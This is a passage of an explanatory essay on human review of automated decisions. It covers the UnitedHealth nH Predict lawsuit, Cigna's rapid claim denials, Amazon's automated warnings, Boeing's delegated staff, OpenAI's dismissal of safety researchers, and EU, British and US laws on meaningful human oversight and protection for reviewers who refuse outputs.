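Julie Karger, a UnitedHealth personnel director, explained why disciplinary records would be hard to search. Personnel files don't include managers' notes, and they generally omit informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal, beyond a code such as "involuntary". Her point was about the cost of a search, but these gaps also mean that a manager could discourage disagreement for years without leaving much for a court to find.

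### Where the Lokken lawsuit stands

The patients' lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the insurance industry.

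The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that NaviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. It cites STAT for this claim and for the 1% target, so it isn't independent evidence of either. It also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that share is weak evidence about the denials that nobody challenged.

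The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study it cites covered a different kind of insurance. Potter gives figures for advance-approval requests under Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans at issue in the lawsuit. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so roughly 10% of all denials were reversed. The true error rate could be higher, because some patients with good cases never appeal, or lower, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor submits new evidence.

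A federal inspector general avoided this problem by sampling denials whether or not anyone had appealed. The inspector general found that 13% of the denied requests from 2019 met Medicare's rules, a result the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites. This figure covers many insurers and decisions made before care began, so it cannot show how often nH Predict's end dates were wrong.

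More recent figures suggest that removing an algorithm does not by itself fix the decisions. NaviHealth stopped running nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. Until that November, it barred frontline reviewers from approving most rehabilitation requests from people already living in nursing homes. Reviewers had to send these requests to physicians, who almost always refused them, according to current and former employees. NaviHealth rejected that description and said the cases needed a physician's expertise.

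By June 2024, both practices had ended. But NaviHealth still denied nursing-home residents' requests nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers, according to inspector general figures in a letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). NaviHealth's patients may have differed from other insurers' patients, or earlier habits or pressures may have persisted after the practices ended.

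The lawsuit concerns who made decisions about care, a narrower question than whether reviewers could safely disagree. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, and the patients say that an algorithm made them instead.

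The case may still produce evidence of the pressure on reviewers. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and physicians since November 2017. The company did not have to produce the tool's source code, rules or underlying data. The case may therefore reveal more about what happened to people who disagreed with the predictions than about how often the predictions were wrong.

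In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops people from suing over prices filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth is using it against the patients' claim that they paid too much for insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised. The patients had argued in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company raised this defence far too late.

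In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set early December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. The court has since asked both sides to propose later deadlines. It has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth's Optum division says the lawsuit "has no merit" (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

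### How monitoring penalises disagreement

A target for a group of patients can make sense. If predictions are right on average, patients who recover early will make up for those who recover late, but this takes a lot of patients. Suppose, as an invented example, that an algorithm predicts 17 days for everyone and is right on average, but the time patients need has a standard deviation of 8 days. The table shows how often a case manager who gives each patient exactly the time they need would still exceed the target by chance.

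| Patients counted | Chance of missing a 3% target | Chance of missing a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (about one month for one case manager) | 33% | 44% |
| 600 (about one year for one case manager) | 6% | 30% |
| 10,000 (many case managers together) | Almost 0% | 2% |

NaviHealth told STAT that it based the 1% target on company-wide data, and the target makes some sense at that scale. But whether one employee meets it in a given month depends mostly on luck. To have a 90% chance of meeting it every month, she would need to get patients out an average of about 1.3 days earlier than they should leave. If the predicted stays were too short overall, she would have to shorten stays even more.

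Tracking how often reviewers override a system can cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer with an 80% catch rate refused about 36, and the reviewer with a 10% catch rate refused about 22. A manager who questions whoever refuses most will question the better reviewer.

This can happen even if the manager doesn't mind disagreement. A log doesn't show which overrides were right, so a high count looks like a problem with the reviewer. The reviewer then has to defend her decisions, while nobody questions a colleague who approves everything. If she responds by overriding less, her count falls and her manager may conclude that the retraining worked.

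### Cigna's doctors and the clock

Measuring reviewers' speed can discourage disagreement even if nobody counts overrides, because checking a case takes longer than accepting the suggested answer. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for those diagnoses. When they did not match, a company doctor signed off on refusing payment.

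*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) used internal records to show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." The refusals took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 5,000 hours they would have taken at one minute per claim.

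Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said that nobody went without treatment because of the reviews, since they took place after patients had received care. Patients could still be left with the bill, though. Potter notes that Cigna is fighting a lawsuit over the system.

If a mismatch always meant that Cigna did not have to pay, the doctors' signatures would have done no harm but added nothing. If some mismatches had a good medical explanation, the doctors could have found it only by opening the patient's file, which they could not have done for most patients in 1.2 seconds.

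The records show how fast the doctors worked, but not what would have happened to a doctor who slowed down. Rucker and Armstrong reported one such case in a 2024 ProPublica article about Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who reviewed other kinds of requests. She said nurses' recommendations to deny care sometimes contained mistakes, so she took time to check them. Her managers told her she was too slow and threatened to fire her. She said some colleagues kept up by copying the nurse's wording and moving on, a practice known as "click and close".

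Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations and expects thorough, independent reviews. Both accounts could be true, because a company can require careful reviews in its policy while its managers measure only how quickly doctors finish them.

Day was checking nurses, not an AI system, but the same pressure would apply to either. (In 2024, California responded to concerns about automated denials with a law on insurers' use of AI.)

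### Amazon's warnings in Baltimore

Amazon tracked the pace of each worker at its Baltimore warehouse with a system that generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors", according to a letter from the company's lawyer to the federal labour board. Lecher (2019) obtained the letter for The Verge's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. About 300 workers at the warehouse lost their jobs over productivity in a little more than a year.

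After the article appeared, Amazon denied that an automatic system fires anyone and said it coaches workers before dismissing them. The denial is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's letter, unless supervisors always looked at a dismissal before it took effect.

The power to override is a weaker check than the power to approve. When a case needs approval, it waits if the reviewer is too busy to look at it. In Baltimore, according to the letter, a warning went ahead unless a supervisor stepped in. A supervisor busy with other duties could therefore let a bad warning through without ever deciding to.

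The letter does not show how often supervisors overrode warnings, or whether doing so hurt their standing. If Amazon judged supervisors partly on their teams' output, cancelling a slow worker's warning might have looked like tolerating slow work, but this is a guess. The case is much better evidence about the pressure on warehouse workers than about the pressure on the supervisors who were supposed to protect them.

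### Boeing's delegated staff

If documents show a target and several former employees separately describe being questioned for missing it, that is good evidence that a target can discourage refusals in a real workplace. But such cases don't show how common this is, because they come to light when somebody complains, leaks documents or sues. An insurer whose reviewers freely disagreed with its algorithm would be unlikely to attract an investigation. Measuring how common the pressure is requires asking people who have no complaint as well as those who do.

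Boeing did this with a group of its own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' staff approve much of their company's work on its behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. They approve designs and test results rather than AI outputs, but they have the same conflict as Ruth.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while they were helping to certify the 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

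The survey shows that pressure was widespread among respondents, but not how often they gave in to it. The 39% figure could be too low if employees who feared retaliation avoided the survey, or too high if those with a grievance were keener to answer. The figures also can't show that pressure on these employees caused the crashes. Investigators blamed several things, including faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond to the aircraft's flight-control software.

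Later inquiries attributed the problem partly to how Boeing had organised the work. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not ensure the delegated staff were independent enough. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 that forbade interference with them and gave the FAA more say over who could do the job.

A panel of experts set up under that law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through their salaries and their ranking for furloughs. Similarly, an insurer that moved Ruth to another department but let her old manager influence her rating would still leave her open to retaliation.

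In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over after the crashes and production problems. Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors would alternate weeks. If the aircraft are similar from week to week, comparing how many defects each group finds would show whether Boeing's staff are as strict as inspectors Boeing doesn't pay. This would be one of the few direct tests of employer dependence outside an experiment.

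### The OpenAI dismissals

People who look for dangers in their own employer's AI models have a similar conflict. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this and say the company put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication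 about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could match on much of what happened and still differ on whether OpenAI was right to punish Korbak for it. A company can have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders, and being a safety researcher does not entitle someone to share everything. But if OpenAI employed Korbak partly to keep METR informed, dismissing him for that would punish him for doing his job. Whether the punishment was right depends on what he shared and what the rules allowed, much as the judgement on Ruth's manager depends on whether her job is to check dates or to process them.

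The reported dispute is about communication with an outside evaluator rather than a refusal to approve something, so it is only indirect evidence about approval steps. Still, a remaining researcher who sees three colleagues lose their jobs may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because she cannot tell exactly where they crossed the line. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without disclosing anything about the three colleagues by publishing what its safety staff may tell outside evaluators and who decides in doubtful cases.

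## What laws and courts require of a human reviewer

Legislators and courts in Europe and the United States have begun to set conditions for human review of automated decisions, so reviewers don't always have to rely on an employer's goodwill. Most concern the reviewer's powers and knowledge, and few concern what happens to her if she rejects a decision.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

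Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

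If Ruth's approval counts as real involvement, the insurer's decision to stop paying falls outside Article 22 and the patient loses its protections. The insurer therefore has a reason to appoint a reviewer even if it doesn't want her to refuse anything.

In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party warned that organisations cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Review has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take, or what protects a reviewer who changes a decision. But a court could interpret "authority" broadly, as more than formal power. In Poland, some managers forbade employment advisers to use their formal power to override an algorithm, and it would be odd to say that those advisers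 had authority.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers it suspected of fraud was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which employees in a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side.

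The court expected Uber to provide the evidence, which matters because drivers cannot see what happens inside a risk team. The ruling also shows that adding a second reviewer is not enough to make a review real. Two people who see the same flags and answer to the same employer may well make the same mistakes.

A lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, a low score led to refusal almost every time. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could lose legal protection because one company calculates the score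 and another uses it.

The SCHUFA test makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by pointing to someone else's approval, but a reviewer can rely strongly on a system and still review its outputs well. Good and bad reviewers can approve nearly the same share of outputs, so a judge couldn't tell them apart by approval rates alone. Evidence of what else the reviewers looked at would help more, and evidence of whether they caught deliberately planted errors would help most.

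### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, though a minister can make regulations specifying cases in which it is or is not.

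Older but more specific guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office says that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should consider factors beyond it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Evidence of that assessment is important because a careful reviewer of a good system will also agree with it most of the time.

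The Act also reduces the incentive to hire someone to rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. Organisations may now openly automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a British insurer could still gain a legal advantage from Ruth's approval.

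### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
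- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Article 14 requires suppliers to make it possible for reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often reviewers may follow wrong outputs. A supplier might argue that a warning in the manual meets this requirement, though warnings alone are a poor remedy.

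"Necessary support" could include enough time, though the Act does not say so. The Act also does not protect reviewers from punishment for refusing an output. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, which would help Ruth if she reported her insurer for a breach, but not if she only refused a date.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Even then, the Act may not cover Ruth. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance and public authorities' decisions about healthcare benefits, but it does not clearly include a private insurer's decision to stop paying for care. A coding agent that asks permission to run commands will usually fall outside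 the list.

The EDPS's 2025 briefing on human oversight deals more directly with a reviewer's position at work. It lists the reviewer's agency and intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, along with the means to intervene and access to information. This is close to the account by Sterz and colleagues, and it would give an auditor grounds to ask about targets and managers. But the briefing is advice, and the EDPS supervises only the EU's own institutions.

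### Protection for people who override platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) protects overseers from their employers. It applies to companies such as Uber that organise work through an app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It also covers systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid the rules by having a person approve what the system recommends.

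Article 10(2) requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee individual decisions effectively. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including authority to override automated decisions. They must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing this work.

That covers much of what safe refusal requires. "Other adverse treatment" seems broad enough to include a bad rating, so if Ruth oversaw decisions at a platform, her manager could not lawfully threaten her with one for refusing. It is harder to judge how the protection applies to targets. If a platform told its overseers to override no more than 1% of decisions and disciplined one who overrode 3%, the overseer would say she was punished for doing her job, while the platform would say she was punished for doing it badly.

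The GDPR has a similar rule for data protection officers, who monitor how their organisation uses personal data. An employer may not dismiss or penalise them for performing their tasks. In a 2022 case about an officer at the German company Leistritz, the EU Court of Justice allowed national laws to give officers stronger protection, as long as employers can still remove one who is unqualified or fails to do the job. If courts treat overseers the same way, disputes will often depend on whether the overrides were competent. An overseer who had done well on planted errors would then have good evidence in her favour.

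It is also unclear whom the protection covers. Article 10(2) protects people in charge of "oversight and evaluation". Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and Article 11 requires that workers have a competent contact person to discuss a decision with. Neither provision mentions protection from dismissal. A platform could therefore argue that an employee who approves suspensions is making decisions rather than overseeing them, and so is not protected. The better reading is that anyone who can override a recommended suspension is exercising oversight, but national laws or courts will have to settle this.

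An overseer may also struggle to prove why she lost her job. Under Article 23, drivers and other platform workers who think a platform dismissed them for using their rights can demand written reasons. If they establish facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had other grounds. Overseers in the office get neither protection under the Article. If her employer's files did not record why it dismissed her, she would have little evidence to show a court.

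Member states had to put the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. According to Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten other countries had completed consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*).

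A person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private employer until national law implements it. Poland was not among the four countries, so an overseer in a team like Uber's in Kraków probably cannot rely on Article 10(2) yet.

### California's corroborating reviewer

California's SB 947 applies to employers who use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on such a system and requires a person to corroborate any decision that relies "primarily" on its output. The law does not define "primarily", so some employers will probably argue that the output was only one factor among several.

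The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. Allowing her to use the system's own data is a serious weakness, because that data may be wrong. If a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle, the reviewer could check the worker's warning against the scanner's log and find that they agree. An earlier version of the law, described in a California Legislature analysis, required "an independent investigation", but those words are not in the final law.

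Unusually, SB 947 bars an employer from using the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. At Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, by contrast, warnings went ahead unless a supervisor stepped in. But SB 947 does not require the reviewer to have any training or a minimum amount of time, and it does not expressly stop an employer from giving the case to a more willing reviewer after the first refuses.

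It is less clear whether the reviewer herself can refuse safely. The law bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, allege a violation, cooperate with an investigation or help to enforce it in any way. A reviewer who reports that her employer ignored her conclusion should therefore have protection. One who declines to corroborate a dismissal would have to argue that her refusal helps to enforce the law. That argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

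### Colorado's evidence that a review was real

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "meaningful human review" in more detail. It covers important decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and government services. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and the review counts only if she "does not default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the categories of data it is based on and the main factors that produced it.

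The law's list includes insurance claims, so it could cover Ruth's dates if her insurer operated in Colorado. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes exemptions for some organisations that comply with other legal obligations. People also have a right to request meaningful review only after a decision has gone against them, so the review works as an appeal rather than an approval step. A company has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

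The attorney general's November 2026 rules say more about the original decision. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes and explains them. If a hiring manager sees a candidate's AI score before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision, which brings the decision under the law. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager:

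- independently reviewed substantial information other than the score
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to conduct the review.

Evidence that the employer made a decision contrary to the system's output also counts. In the rules' example, a manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at the scores can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

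Requiring evidence is better than accepting an employer's word, and requiring evidence of time spent makes reviews like those of Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds per claim, very hard to defend. Evidence of disagreement is less useful, because even a reviewer who misses most harmful outputs will usually refuse something. An employer could also tell reviewers to refuse a few outputs to create this evidence.

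The statute's definition does not protect a reviewer from her employer. But according to the law firm Ogletree, under the state's August 2026 draft rules, the person handling a requested review should, where feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. This is a sensible precaution, since few employees would want to tell their boss about a mistake the boss had made. The November rules bar AI from assisting in a requested review and require the review to finish within 45 days.

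The law applies from 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. The state has adopted the rules, but they are not yet final.

### The legal tests side by side

The table compares what each law requires of the reviewer's position. The GDPR row includes the 2018 guidelines, and the British row covers only the Act.

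| Law | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Protection for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | To change the decision | Yes | All relevant data | Not mentioned | None |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Only "meaningful" involvement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| EU AI Act | To disregard, override or reverse an output | Competence and training | System's limits and how to interpret it | Perhaps, as "necessary support" | Only for reporting breaches |
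| Platform Work Directive | To override decisions | Competence and training | Not specified for overseers | Enough staff | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| California's SB 947 | Employer may not use an output the reviewer rejects | Not mentioned | System's own data or other evidence | Not mentioned | Unclear, unless she reports a violation |
| Colorado's law and rules | To approve, modify or override | Training, and expertise as evidence | Primary evidence and main factors behind the output | As evidence of a real review | None in the definition |

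The laws do more about a reviewer's dependence on the AI system than about dependence on an employer. Amber Lynch, the occupational therapist whom NaviHealth dismissed, had relevant training and could see her patients' records, so she might have met a test of competence and part of a test of information. But her complaints were about her caseload and the target for length of stay, and most of these laws leave out requirements for time and protection or mention them only vaguely.

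None of the tests requires an employer to measure how often reviewers catch errors. A reviewer could meet every condition in the table and still miss many errors, as even very experienced radiologists did. The conditions are reasonable to require, but meeting them does not show that the reviewer's approval means much.

### Employers' objections on cost

Employers object that these duties are expensive and vague. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. It asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appeared. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, told the Guardian that California's new laws were unrealistic in requiring "10 hoops" for each tool (quoted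 in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026).

Proper review can take a lot of time. Even one minute per claim would have taken Cigna's doctors about 50 times as long as they spent. That is a good reason to estimate the burden of review before choosing which decisions need a reviewer. It is also a reason not to describe what those doctors did as human review. If the burden of proper review outweighs the harm it prevents, an employer can defend automating the decision, but it should then tell the people affected that nobody is checking.

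The laws also differ on when review becomes necessary. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) argues that Colorado's law applies too easily, because it covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision. The group prefers California's separate privacy rules, which apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Those rules also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They count a person as involved if she can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

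A narrower threshold would spare employers from documenting uses of AI that hardly matter, but it would also restore much of the incentive to add a reviewer who makes little difference. Colorado's approach seems better for decisions that could leave someone without a job or medical care, because anyone who wants the exemption has to show what the reviewer did.

### Workers' objections on enforcement

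Workers and their advocates complain that nobody will enforce the duties in SB 947. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue their employers, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final law leaves enforcement to public prosecutors and the state's Labor Commissioner, and a change in wording made enforcement by the Commissioner optional. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

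Suppose that properly corroborating a dismissal takes two hours and costs an employer $120. An employer who cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of having to pay was above 24%. The employer could owe more in a real case, because prosecutors or the Commissioner can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees. Once they show that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

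Enforcers still have to find the cases. The dismissed worker learns from the notice that a person corroborated the output, but not how long the review took or whether another reviewer had refused to corroborate it. The reviewer may be the only person willing to reveal this, so weak protection for her also makes the rest of the law harder to enforce.

Colorado's attorney general enforces the state's law, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. That may be reasonable for a badly worded notice, but it works less well for a sham review, because by then the person harmed may have taken another job or paid for their own care.

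European penalties can be much higher. Data protection authorities can fine companies that breach the European Union directive's rules on algorithmic management up to the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But they argue that workers should not have to secure their rights one lawsuit at a time, and they want the Commission to act against governments that missed the deadline to implement the directive. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

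Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If these reports are accurate, a review before deactivation could have kept some of them from losing work. The survey does not show whether anyone had reviewed the original decisions.

### Whether protected reviewers refuse more

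Legal texts cannot show whether a reviewer protected from dismissal rejects harmful outputs more often than one without that protection. A protected reviewer may not know about the protection, or may doubt that a court would believe her. Protection also will not change her mind if she has come to believe the answers that suit her employer.

An expert panel found that retaliation was still possible at Boeing more than three years after Congress banned interference with the company's delegated safety staff, which is a reason to be cautious. The threat of losing their licence also failed to keep auditors in Gujarat honest.

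EU countries are implementing the Platform Work Directive at different times, so researchers could test whether legal protection helps overseers catch errors. They could give deliberately wrong suspension recommendations to overseers in Italy and in a country that has not yet changed its law, then repeat the test once it does. If overseers caught more errors after their country's law changed, protection might be the reason. But each new law would also bring other changes, such as better information for workers, so researchers would need to ask overseers separately what they expected to happen if they refused a recommendation. The study would also need platforms with overseers in both countries, because a company that reviews all its cases from one office would have no overseers in a second country to compare.
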